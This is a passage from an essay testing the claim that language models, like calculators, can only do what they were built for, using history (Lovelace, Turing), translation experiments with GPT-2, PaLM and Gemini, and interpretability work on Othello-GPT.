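More than a century before the pocket calculator, Ada Lovelace's *Notes by the Translator* (1843) compared two machines designed by the English mathematician Charles Babbage, one for a single kind of sum and the other general. Her notes accompanied an article about the general machine, which Babbage never completed.

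Babbage intended the simpler machine, the Difference Engine, for nautical and astronomical tables. As Lovelace pointed out, it could only add, so it relied on mathematical tricks that reduce other problems to addition. For example, the gaps between the square numbers 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7, each 2 more than the last. The machine could get the next gap, 9, by adding 2 to 7, and the next square, 25, by adding that gap to 16.

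The Analytical Engine would take its instructions from punched cards, like those that controlled the patterns on a Jacquard loom. By changing the cards, a user could make it compute any function whose steps were known. Lovelace thought it might even act on things other than numbers. She suggested that it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between musical notes in a suitable form. She insisted that the engine did not "occupy common ground with mere 'calculating machines'".

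Lovelace's objection therefore does not support the view that computers are limited to one task. Her objection was about where the results come from. The engine, she wrote, has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". She thought it could follow an analysis but not anticipate one. She introduced these remarks as a warning against exaggeration, but in the same passage she warned that people who have overrated a new thing often go on to undervalue it.

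Her objection still allows a machine to give people numbers they have never seen, if they know how to calculate them. She worked through a program for the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in several branches of mathematics, and showed that 25 operation cards would be enough however many of the numbers the user wanted. She wrote that it was "by no means necessary" for anyone to have worked out a formula before the engine solved it, as long as people knew the series of operations.

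### Turing's replies

Turing answered Lovelace in his 1950 paper, where he defended the possibility that a machine could pass for a human in a typed conversation. Just before that answer, he discussed claims of the form "you will never be able to make one to do X", and his explanation of them fits the calculator argument well. He wrote that people see thousands of machines, notice that "each is designed for a very limited purpose" and is useless for even a slightly different one, and conclude that all machines must be like this. He compared these people to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

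He also suggested that many of these limitations came from small storage capacity. That is partly right, because a machine with 80 bytes cannot behave in many different ways. But more storage is not enough by itself, because even an enormous dictionary of stored pairs would have trouble with "light".

Turing's first reply to Lovelace is that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer. If some step-by-step machine could learn or "think for itself", the Engine could have mimicked it, given enough storage and speed and a suitable program. Lovelace had no evidence that the Engine could originate anything, but that did not show that it couldn't. This is a fair point about her evidence, but it assumes that such a machine is possible, and someone who doubts that any machine can originate anything has no reason to accept that assumption.

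Turing next considered the version of the objection that says a machine can never do anything "really new". He asked who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed that teaching had planted, or come from following well-known general principles. The objector therefore needs a standard that humans meet and machines fail, and independence from what one was taught is a doubtful candidate. Turing's question does not show that machines originate anything.

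He then turned to the claim that machines can never surprise us, and replied that they often surprised him, usually because he had calculated in a hurry and made wrong assumptions. He thought that people who deny this assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences, a mistake he considered common among philosophers and mathematicians. Elsewhere in the paper he gave a good example, a small program he had written for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one. An observer could not have listed the program's outputs in advance, even though it only followed fixed instructions.

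Turing's last reply concerns machines that learn. He estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write a program for his conversation game, and he wanted a quicker method. He proposed to build a simple "child" machine and educate it, partly through rewards that would make a behaviour more likely and punishments that would make it less likely. He thought these alone would carry too little information, so the teacher should also be able to give orders in some language. He had tried to teach one such machine, but admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

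Turing expected readers to find a learning machine paradoxical, since a machine's rules are supposed to describe everything it will ever do. He answered that learning changes only less fundamental rules, as when a country amends its laws under a constitution that stays the same. He wrote that the machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", so he found it strange to say that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do.

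This reply applies well to language models. Their training procedure stays the same while it changes the parameters, and developers can read every parameter but often cannot explain what a group of them contributes. However, the reply answers only part of the calculator argument. Turing's teacher still has lessons in mind, and a pupil might learn only those lessons. The reply shows that a machine can acquire a skill without anyone writing down the steps, but it does not settle whether machines acquire skills that nobody set out to teach.

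### Surprise and originality

Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, argues that Turing changed the subject when he brought in surprise, a word Lovelace never used. A rainbow can surprise someone without originating anything, and a friend's theorem can be original without surprising someone who expected it of her. In a BBC broadcast a year after his paper, Turing was still inclined to say that a machine had originated something if it did something interesting that its programmers had not anticipated. Delacroix objects that this test depends almost entirely on the observer.

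She separates trivial surprises, which happen because people calculate badly or know too little, from surprises that make people rethink what they believed. She also asks whether the surprise came from an attempt to be original. The surprises caused by Turing's hurried sums were trivial and did not come from such an attempt.

Delacroix's more difficult case is move 37, played by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. None of the experts had anticipated the move's value, and it made them reconsider their understanding of the game. This was more than a trivial surprise, but the move was one of many that the rules allow, and Delacroix thinks the experts, rather than AlphaGo, did the originating when they recognised its importance. AlphaGo had what she calls operational autonomy, like a pupil who has mastered long division. Creative autonomy would include the ability to question and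 change the rules. In her account, originating something also requires interpreting other people's expectations well enough to challenge them and still be understood.

Delacroix is right that surprise is poor evidence of originality, including in language models. Developers who are surprised when a model translates have failed to predict it, perhaps because they did not know what was in the training data. Her view of what machines lack is weaker. She wrote in 2021 that current systems were far from having the necessary skill in interpretation, and chatbots have changed a great deal since. Her definition also makes the question hard to test, because two identical outputs could differ in whether anyone, or anything, was trying to be original.

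The calculator argument, though, raises only the narrower question of what a machine can do. A competent translator of washing-machine manuals may never originate anything in Delacroix's sense, and AlphaGo's move was equally strong whoever deserves the credit. Even if Lovelace is right about origination, a machine could still have abilities that its builders did not plan.

### A modern version of Lovelace

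In *No Ghost in the Machine*, an essay in The American Scholar from about 2020, Mark Halpern defends Lovelace against Turing and thinks her remark is still the basis for understanding computers. He reads it as two claims: a computer can do only what we know how to instruct it to do, and it can do all that we know how to instruct it to do. For Halpern, the second claim explains why computers keep achieving impressive things, and the first is why he does not call any of it thinking. Turing had suggested that Lovelace left open the possibility of machine originality. Halpern calls this "shabby" because he thinks Turing knew she meant "only".

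Halpern may well be right about what Lovelace meant, but the "only" claim is hard to defend for machine learning, and his own example shows why. He describes a program that learns to recognise cats from thousands of pictures, without anyone telling it how. He writes that people do not know what the finished program looks for, and that it might be responding to a single pixel in the corner of each picture. He expects the achievement to look like ordinary software once investigators find out.

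That could happen, but the program would still recognise cats after an explanation was found. The programmers knew how to order it to adjust its parameters until it did better on the examples, but they did not know how to order it to recognise cats, at least not as a series of steps. If knowing how to train the program counts as knowing how to order the result, then "only what we know how to order" includes everything that training can produce, and Halpern would need another reason to exclude an unplanned ability. If it does not count, the cat program is a counterexample.

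Halpern could answer that his subject is thinking and responsibility, not the range of tasks a machine can do. He even holds that Deep Blue did not play chess, because it avoided the demands on memory, concentration and stamina that make the game hard for people. Deep Blue could still beat people, and this objection, like the claim that computers only simulate calculation, is about what to call the performance.

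### Other comparisons with calculators

Writers use the calculator for several other purposes, and some of these writers accept that AI systems can do many things. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell recounts an argument that superhuman AI is nothing to worry about, because calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. The argument works only if the AI is as narrow as a calculator, which is the point in dispute.

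Kelly writes in The Technium that "your calculator is a genius in math" to make a different point: intelligence has many dimensions, and a machine can be far ahead of people in one and have no ability in the others. He adds that a general-purpose mind cannot match specialised ones at everything, since engineering always involves trade-offs. A calculator does add more reliably and with less computation than a language model, which supports him, but the language model can still add.

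Simon Willison, whose blog carried Bucci's objection to the comparison, had suggested thinking of ChatGPT as a "calculator for words". He was advising people to treat the model as a tool for working on text, not as a search engine. Translation is a task one would expect a calculator of this kind to do.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, make the most careful use of the comparison. They call calculators capable, because engineers have given them many efficient methods for solving arithmetical problems. They do not call calculators intelligent, because intelligence in their sense means doing more with less, and a calculator cannot draw analogies between its methods or easily modify one into a new capability. A physicist can take the inverse-square law from gravity and apply it to electric charge or sound. They write that a gifted mathematician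 is closer to a system for making analogies, with rather poor calculators inside it, and is not "a vast assemblage of diverse calculators".

Krakauer and colleagues conclude that language models show, at best, capabilities that emerged in training, and that intelligence of the human kind remains unproven. This is compatible with a model that translates, writes code and summarises contracts, because a large enough collection of calculators could do all three. It is less clear that such a model cannot modify its rules. A user can ask it to redo a translation in simpler words or as a rhyme, and a calculator cannot take instructions like these. Krakauer and colleagues would want to know whether the model does this with a few compact concepts or with a huge number of separate tricks, which cannot be determined from its answers alone.

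A calculator can multiply eight-digit numbers faster than anyone alive and have no other skill, so excellence at one task is no evidence of ability at another. But we know the calculator's limits from its keys, memory and program, and these give no reason to think that a language model cannot translate. The computer's universality and the model's arithmetic do not show that it can, either. A copy of GPT-2 with random parameters does as many multiplications per token as the trained one but cannot translate. We can find out whether a trained model can translate by giving it sentences and having someone who knows both languages check the results.

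## Translation by systems that were not built to translate

Since at least 2019, researchers have given language models sentences to translate. These experiments test the calculator argument more directly than comparing machines can.

### A purpose-built translator

A purpose-built translator learns from sentences paired with their translations. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, trained a French-to-English translator on about 40.8 million such pairs. Its encoder turns the French sentence into lists of numbers, and its decoder uses those numbers to produce an English sentence one token at a time. Training adjusts both parts so that the decoder gives a higher probability to each successive token of the English translation.

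Even a purpose-built French-to-English translator predicts the next token. It differs from a language model in that all its training examples are translations and it always starts from a French sentence. The calculator argument applies well to it. If someone types "Quelle heure est-il ?", it will output "What time is it?" rather than the time, and no prompt will make it write a limerick.

### How BLEU grades a translation

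Grading translations by hand is slow, so researchers often use BLEU, an automatic score that Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002. It measures how far a machine's translation overlaps with a reference, which is a person's translation of the same sentence:

BLEU = 100 × *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

Here *p*₁ is the proportion of words in the machine's translation that also appear in the reference, and *p*₂, *p*₃ and *p*₄ are the same proportion for runs of two, three and four words. A repeated word counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference, so a machine cannot score well by repeating a common word such as "the". *B* penalises short translations. It is 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise *e* to the power of 1 − *r*/*c*, where *r* is the length of the reference and *c* that of the translation.

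Suppose the reference is "she put the kettle on the table this morning". The two invented translations in the table also have nine words, so *B* is 1.

| Machine's translation | Words | Runs of two | Runs of three | Runs of four | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she put the kettle under the table this morning | 8 of 9 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 2 of 6 | 60 |
| this morning she placed the kettle on the table | 8 of 9 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 7 | 2 of 6 | 53 |

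The translation that puts the kettle in the wrong place gets the higher score, because the correct one changes the word order. Researchers therefore pool the counts from hundreds or thousands of sentences, which evens out some of these scoring errors. Scores from different test sets are still not directly comparable. The purpose-built French translator scored 42.0 on about a thousand sentences from Wikipedia.

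A related score, chrF, compares runs of characters, so it gives some credit for the right word with the wrong ending. A variant called chrF++ also accounts for word order.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI did not build GPT-2 to translate, and its researchers removed non-English pages from the training data. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested its translation anyway in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They gave the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, a prompt containing several pairs written as "English sentence = French sentence", followed by a new English sentence and an equals sign. The program picked the most probable token at each step, and the researchers took the first sentence it produced as the translation.

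GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU from English to French on a 2014 test set, slightly worse than replacing each word with its equivalent in a word list, which is roughly what the language calculators of 1979 did. It scored 11.5 from French to English, and Radford and colleagues attribute the higher score to its strong model of English. GPT-2's French-to-English score beat several earlier systems that had learned without sentence pairs, but the best such system scored 33.5.

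Translations that score 5 or 11.5 are too unreliable to count as a capability. But the scores still surprised the researchers, who thought they had removed the French from the training text. A language detector found about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of text, or 0.025 per cent. At six bytes a word, that is roughly 1.7 million words, or about twenty novels. Earlier systems that learned without sentence pairs commonly used about 500 times as much French.

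Some incidental translations had also survived in the English pages used to train GPT-2. In one, a speaker complains about the word "perfume" and says that the French "parfum" is somewhat better. Another gives an ungrammatical French question with both a natural and a literal English translation.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Briakou and colleagues describe the translations of GPT-3 and similar models as surprisingly strong, especially into English and with examples in the prompt. But OpenAI had also stopped filtering out text in other languages, and about 7 per cent of the words in GPT-3's training data were not English. Comparing the two models therefore cannot separate the effect of scale from the effect of training on more non-English text.

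### Translations hidden in the training data

A defender of the calculator argument can reply that training does not have to be deliberate. If French sentences appear next to their English translations in the training text, a model that learns to predict the text also learns to predict translations. It has practised translating, just as a purpose-built system has, and its ability seems new only because the developers did not notice the translations in their data. On this view, later models translate well because they have seen many more translations than GPT-2, which had seen few and translated badly.

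Briakou and colleagues tested this idea on PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. It was trained on 780 billion tokens, far too much text for anyone to read. To find passages with stretches of both English and one of 44 other languages, they used a program that labels the language of each token. A second program then matched sentences in the two languages that had similar meanings.

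They found that 1.4 per cent of the passages were bilingual, though many of these contained no translation. Of 100 English–French passages they checked by hand, 24 had unrelated text in the two languages on the same web page. But 0.34 per cent of all passages contained at least one translated sentence, for a total of more than 30 million translation pairs, with thousands for even the rarest of the 44 languages. The real numbers are probably higher, because the search covered only whole sentences translated to or from English.

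The translations hidden in PaLM's data were also good. Briakou and colleagues trained a purpose-built translation model on 3.3 million of the French–English pairs, and it scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 when trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset.

Researchers often ask for a translation by writing a label such as "French:" after the English text, and this was one of the most frequent labels in the translation pairs found in the data. A label in the target language, such as "Français:", worked better. When the prompt had no examples, it raised the quality of translations out of English by about 14 chrF points, mostly because PaLM answered in the right language 97 per cent of the time instead of 69 per cent.

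All this supports the objection but does not show how much the translation pairs contributed. To measure that, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM on different selections of the data, replacing what they removed with other text. The table gives average BLEU scores for translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, with no examples in the prompt.

| Training data | Model with 1 billion parameters | Model with 8 billion parameters |
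|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Translation pairs removed | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| All bilingual text removed | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| All non-English text removed | 1.1 | 17.3 |

The smaller model lost more than half its score without the translation pairs, although the passages containing them made up only 0.5 per cent of its training data. The larger model lost less than 2 points out of 24, so it must have got most of its skill from something else, probably from training on a great deal of text in each language separately.

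The last row is weaker evidence than it appears that a model can translate after reading only English. The language detector makes mistakes, so some foreign text remained, and the filters would also have missed translations of single words, such as "parfum". These models may therefore have seen some translations. The model could also translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet, many of whose words resemble English ones.

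PaLM had seen translations in every language the researchers studied, so the objection is right on that point. But the results for the larger model do not fit the stronger claim that a model translates only because of those examples. Briakou and colleagues did not retrain the full PaLM without them, so the effect at that size is unknown, though the loss in translation quality shrank as the models grew.

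The full PaLM model also translated nearly as well as a purpose-built system. With five examples in the prompt, it averaged 40.6 BLEU from the same four languages on the same Wikipedia sentences, while the purpose-built French translator scored 42.0. The comparison is rough because the translator's score covers only French. PaLM had only been pretrained, so there was no later stage in which developers might have taught it to translate.

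### The Bengali claim

In April 2023 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* brought a similar question to a much larger audience. James Manyika, a senior Google executive, said in an interview that a Google model "can now translate all of Bengali" (AIwire, 2023). According to Fox News, the segment showed PaLM answering questions in Bengali and English. The programme's Twitter account went further, claiming that the model had spoken a foreign language "it was never trained to know".

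Mitchell (2023), a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote on Twitter that this "appears to be a lie". BuzzFeed News reported that she pointed to Google's own paper on PaLM, which gave Bengali's share of the training data as 0.026 per cent. That is almost the same as the share of French in GPT-2's data, but PaLM's data were so large that this share would be about 200 million tokens. Mitchell also mentioned a 2022 demonstration in which, according to The Daily Beast, Google had already shown PaLM responding to prompts in Bengali.

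Mitchell said that a prompt in Bengali had led the model to use what it had already learned of the language. Emily Bender objected instead to the word "all", asking how anyone could test whether a model translates all of Bengali.

Briakou and colleagues published their search of PaLM's training data the following month, and it strengthens Mitchell's case. They found translations in 44 languages, including thousands between Bengali and English, as well as ordinary Bengali text.

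Manyika may have meant only that nobody at Google had set out to teach the model to translate Bengali. That claim about the builders' purpose could well be true, but the Twitter account turned it into a false claim about the training data. CBS did not respond on the record to BuzzFeed News. NDTV reports that the clip has since gone viral again, and describes the model more defensibly as not specifically trained for the task.

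### Kalamang, a language almost absent from the web

Mitchell also said that AI cannot speak a well-formed language it has never had access to. Testing this requires a language missing from the training data, and Kalamang, from western New Guinea, comes close. *Cartridges* (2025) describes Kalamang as having "virtually no web presence" when introducing Machine Translation from One Book, a test that Tanzer and co-authors designed.

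The test gives a language model a prompt containing a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and about 375 sentence pairs. The model then translates new sentences. Its parameters do not change, so nearly all the information it can use about Kalamang comes from the prompt.

Google ran this test on Gemini 1.5, a language model that accepts prompts of up to a million tokens, and reported that it translated about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) give several reasons for caution in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*. The test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction. Google also asked the human learner, who was not fluent in Kalamang, to rate both the model's translations and their own.

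Aycock and colleagues wanted to know which part of the book was useful. They separated its example sentences and word pairs from its explanations of grammar, and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper version of the model. The table shows some of the resulting chrF++ scores on 100 sentences.

| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
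| Grammar explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Example sentences and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book and 400 more sentence pairs | 43.7 | 46.1 |

Most of the benefit came from the examples, although the explanations were more than four times as long. Adding the explanations to the examples made no real difference to translation into English. It raised the score for translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points, but a statistical analysis suggested that this was because the whole book contained more of the test's words than the examples alone. Aycock and colleagues found no evidence that the model could use grammatical explanations to translate. A larger model might do better, but they did not test Gemini 1.5 Pro because of its cost.

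The model could use some grammatical information for other tasks. When it had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a scrambled version, it did best when given the examples and a list of the language's grammatical features, such as its word order.

A purpose-built system also did well. Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned NLLB, a small translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the book's sentence pairs for an hour on a single graphics processor. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, and 28.6 into English, clearly worse than Gemini.

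Gemini's scores suggest that Mitchell was broadly right, because the model could do very little in Kalamang without the materials. But those materials were in the prompt, not the training data, and did not include translations of the test sentences, so the model had to combine words and patterns from the examples in new ways. This is real generalization to a new language, even if the results were poor. The same model scored about 65 when translating Nepali into English, although on a different test.

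Kalamang is still used as a test. *SIEVE* (2026), for instance, uses it but avoids printing examples in case they leak into future training data. The precaution may have come too late, because Kalamang already had a published dictionary and more than 3,000 sentence pairs in 2024. If a newer model scored well, researchers would need to check whether its training data included them.

### Translation contests in 2025 and 2026

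For widely spoken languages, general-purpose models now compete with purpose-built translators. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a contest in which professional annotators mark errors in translations, and in 2025 it covered 60 systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, performed best overall, winning in 14 language pairs. Dranch, who co-wrote that paper and works for a translation technology company, adds in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (2025) that dedicated engines such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below language models on every task.

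Human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs that people evaluated. Each human translation was one person's or agency's attempt, so this does not mean that Gemini translates better than every professional. The best systems still had trouble with unusual input, specialist terms and grammatical gender in some languages.

The contest also showed the danger of relying on automatic scores. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for every language pair except one, but human annotators rated it considerably lower than the top systems.

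The 2026 contest includes translation from English into Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi, all much smaller languages. WMT (2026) offers entrants training data for these languages, so they are not unseen. The organisers also planned to attach instructions to the texts, such as a request for a formal tone or a list of required terms. A translation system that accepts only the text to be translated cannot follow such instructions.

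*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes entering all 23 translation directions by prompting language models. The models wrote a series of translations, each refining earlier attempts, and then compared them in pairs to choose the best. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked the 2026 entries automatically, with general-purpose systems such as GPT 5.5 near the top and small open models near the bottom. A language model did the grading, so this ranking is weaker evidence than the human ratings of 2025.

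*North Small Translate* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, describes an older test, WMT24++, as mostly "solved" by the best systems and the 2026 test as much harder. Cohere used another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to grade its own system because older automatic scores no longer agree well with human judgements.

### Which premises survive

The calculator argument's conclusion that a language model cannot translate is false. Its premise that a system can do nothing outside its function is also false, if "function" means the builders' purpose or the training objective. OpenAI tried to keep French out of GPT-2's training data, but the model still learned to translate a little. PaLM was pretrained to predict all kinds of text, with no special reward for translation, and it translated nearly as well as a purpose-built system. The contest winners are weaker evidence because their later training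 may have included translations.

If "function" means the training data, these results do not refute the premise. PaLM's training data contained millions of translations, and Gemini needed examples of Kalamang in its prompt. The experiments with smaller models show that a model can translate much better than its translation examples alone would explain, but they do not show that it could translate without any such examples. Kalamang was a new language for Gemini, but translation was not a new kind of task, since its training data almost certainly included translations between many other languages. Translation is so common on the web that it is a poor test of whether a model can do something entirely absent from its data.

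## Why training on one objective can produce many skills

PaLM learned to translate without any special reward for it. The usual explanation is that text contains many kinds of problem, and a model that can solve them predicts the text better.

### A small gain in the average loss

In pretraining, the training objective is the prediction error from the kettle example, averaged over all the tokens in the training text. Researchers call this average the loss. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

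*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁)

Here *xᵢ* is the token in position *i*, *p* is the probability the model gave it after receiving all the earlier tokens, and Σ means adding up the results for every position. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. An error of 8 nats means the model gave the actual token a probability of about 1 in 3,000, and an error of 1 nat means a probability of about 37 per cent.

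Nothing in the formula mentions arithmetic or translation. But suppose that one token in every 10,000 completes a sum or a translation, and that a model without the necessary skill has an average error of 8 nats on these tokens. If acquiring the skill cuts the error to 1 nat, the average loss falls by

(8 − 1) / 10,000 = 0.0007 nats

If the loss was 2 nats before, this is an improvement of 0.035 per cent, which a developer watching the average would probably miss.

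The gain still affects training, because the training program calculates an adjustment from every token. Under the simple update rule described earlier, the score of the actual token rises by almost the full step size if the model gave it a probability of 1 in 3,000, but by only a hundredth of that if the model gave it a probability of 99 per cent. Difficult tokens therefore have a much larger effect than easy ones. Even if they made up only one token in 10,000, there would be 78 million of them in a training text as long as PaLM's. Adjustments that help with many sums add up, while later training tends to reverse an adjustment that helps with one sum and spoils others.

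Training to predict text can also favour methods over memorised answers. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of continuing the text "2534 + 7261 =". There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and a method for adding would cover all of them. Storing every answer would take a great many parameters, and most of the pairs will never appear in the training text.

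The same reasoning applies to skills that are harder to name. In an example from Nolfi, a chest in a story contains only an old key, and somebody picks up the key. The person might then unlock a door, but would not take an apple out of the chest. A model that keeps track of what is in the chest will predict the next sentence better. Nolfi thinks such indirect learning works for language models partly because prediction error is a reliable measure of their skills and partly because they have so much text to learn from. He adds that the more indirect the connection between a skill and the rewarded task, the less likely training is to produce the skill.

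### Which skills come first

Michaud and colleagues turn this reasoning into a theory about the order in which models acquire skills. They propose that predicting text requires very many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained model should learn those first. The table uses invented figures to show how this would work for four skills.

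| Skill | Tokens that need it | Fall in error on those tokens | Fall in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a quotation | 1 in 200 | 2 nats | 0.01 |
| Recalling a capital city | 1 in 5,000 | 4 nats | 0.0008 |
| Completing a sum | 1 in 10,000 | 7 nats | 0.0007 |
| Translating from a very rare language | 1 in 10 million | 8 nats | 0.0000008 |

In the simplest version of the theory, every skill cuts the error by the same amount, so the order in which a model learns skills depends only on how often each skill is needed to predict the text. Michaud and colleagues assume that these frequencies follow a power law, with the *k*-th most common skill needed in proportion to *k* to the power of −(α + 1). The part of the loss that a model can still remove is then proportional to *n* to the power of −α, where *n* is the number of skills learned. For the Pythia family of language models, they measured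 α at about 0.083. At that value, doubling the number of skills removes only about 6 per cent of the removable loss, so on this account a model could gain many skills while its loss fell only slightly.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network received a string of 100 zeros and ones and had to determine whether three particular positions contained an odd or even number of ones. Each subtask used different positions, and some subtasks came up far more often than others. Networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, but the average over all 500 fell smoothly.

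This shows the mechanism can work, but Michaud and colleagues built the problem to suit the theory. Their evidence from language models is weaker. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by how each token would change the model's parameters. Many of the groups matched a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell off at a rate of −1.24, compared with the −1.08 that the theory predicts, and Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. They also found that the error on most tokens fell gradually as models grew. They say their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces.

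In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) directly measured the order in which language models learn skills. They gave 91 simple tasks to copies of the models saved at different points in pretraining, and recorded when each model first passed a fixed level of accuracy on each task. Copying came early in all the models. Changing words to capitals came next, then changes such as "run" to "running", and then tasks that need knowledge, including translation. Sums with several steps came late. The order was similar across 45 pairs of models, with an average correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order.

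Some of these models were trained mainly on ordinary prose, and others on a mixture that included a lot of computer code. Frequency may therefore not be the whole explanation, unless the basic skills are about equally common in both. Liu and colleagues favour the explanation that some skills depend on others. They built 38 of the tasks by chaining simpler ones, such as translating a word and then reversing its letters. In 54 of 76 comparisons, models learned the combined task no earlier than any of its parts. The other 22 were exceptions. The agreement between models also fell substantially when Liu and colleagues measured each model against its own best score instead of a fixed level. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists further explanations from other researchers, including "domino" effects and broad training that supplies the prerequisites for a narrower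 skill.

Pretraining probably produces basic skills in a fairly regular order, with simpler and more useful skills tending to come first. Whether those skills are really separate units is still uncertain.

### A model that saw only game moves

It is hard to tell from a chatbot's answers whether it tracks what is in the chest or has just seen many similar sentences, so researchers have studied a much smaller problem, the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of the discs already on the board.

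In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four that already have discs on them at the start. The training data did not include the rules, the colours of the discs or the shape of the board, so the model had no information about which squares were next to each other.

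After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. This copy had an error rate of 0.02 per cent, even though the test included games with the missing opening.

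Li and colleagues then looked for the board inside the model. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to work out whether a square was empty, black or white from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes between input and output. At best, the probes were wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26 per cent of the time on a network with random parameters, so most of the information came from what the model had learned.

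Simpler probes, which only add up weighted activations, were wrong for at least 20 per cent of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found out why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The model records each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. This makes sense because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. When they trained simple probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy rose to 99.6 per cent.

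A probe can find information that the network never uses, so both groups also changed the model's internal board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until a probe's output changed to a different colour for one square, then let the calculation continue. If the model was using its internal board, its predictions should now match the legal moves in the altered position. Across 1,000 cases, the new predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors by that standard, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. The method worked even for positions that no legal game can reach. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a single set of numbers to the activations in each layer.

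Othello-GPT therefore learned to track the board because this helped it predict moves, although nobody rewarded it for doing so. The finding is not limited to one type of model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and report that all of them learned the layout of the board.

But Othello-GPT is still narrow. It learned an intermediate skill that serves its only task, and it cannot translate languages, for example. A language model's wide range of skills must come largely from the range of problems in its training text.

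### A board made of many small rules

Later work raised doubts about how tidy the internal board is. An interim report from 2024, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, concludes that the model probably works out the position from many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule is roughly that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are not blank, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This is sometimes wrong, and rules in later layers then correct it. The report also describes hundreds of neurons (single units of the network) that respond almost only to particular disc patterns that make a certain move legal. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which is useful because corner squares are rarely legal early on.

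The report acknowledges that the model might also contain a compact method. Commenters questioned whether a bag of rules really differs from an algorithm. One pointed out that any fast parallel calculation looks like a mass of small local checks to someone who can't see the program behind it. Another noted that the obvious method, updating the board after each move, can take up to 60 sequential steps, and the model has only eight layers. Something like a collection of shortcuts may be close to the best that a network of this design can do.

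Nanda and colleagues had also found signs of shortcuts. From about the middle of a game, the model often computed the legal moves in a layer before its representation of the full board became correct. It may have simpler ways to find legal moves when few squares are empty.

Krakauer and colleagues cite the heuristics as a reason for caution and say there is weak evidence that the internal board causes the model's predictions. That seems too harsh, given how closely the predictions followed the edited boards. Their caution about the heuristics is more convincing, since a board assembled from many local rules is a less compact model of the game than the early papers suggested.

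### How language models add

A calculator has an adder circuit that handles every sum in the same way. A language model has no such circuit unless training produces one, and in the models researchers have examined, training seems to have produced something else.

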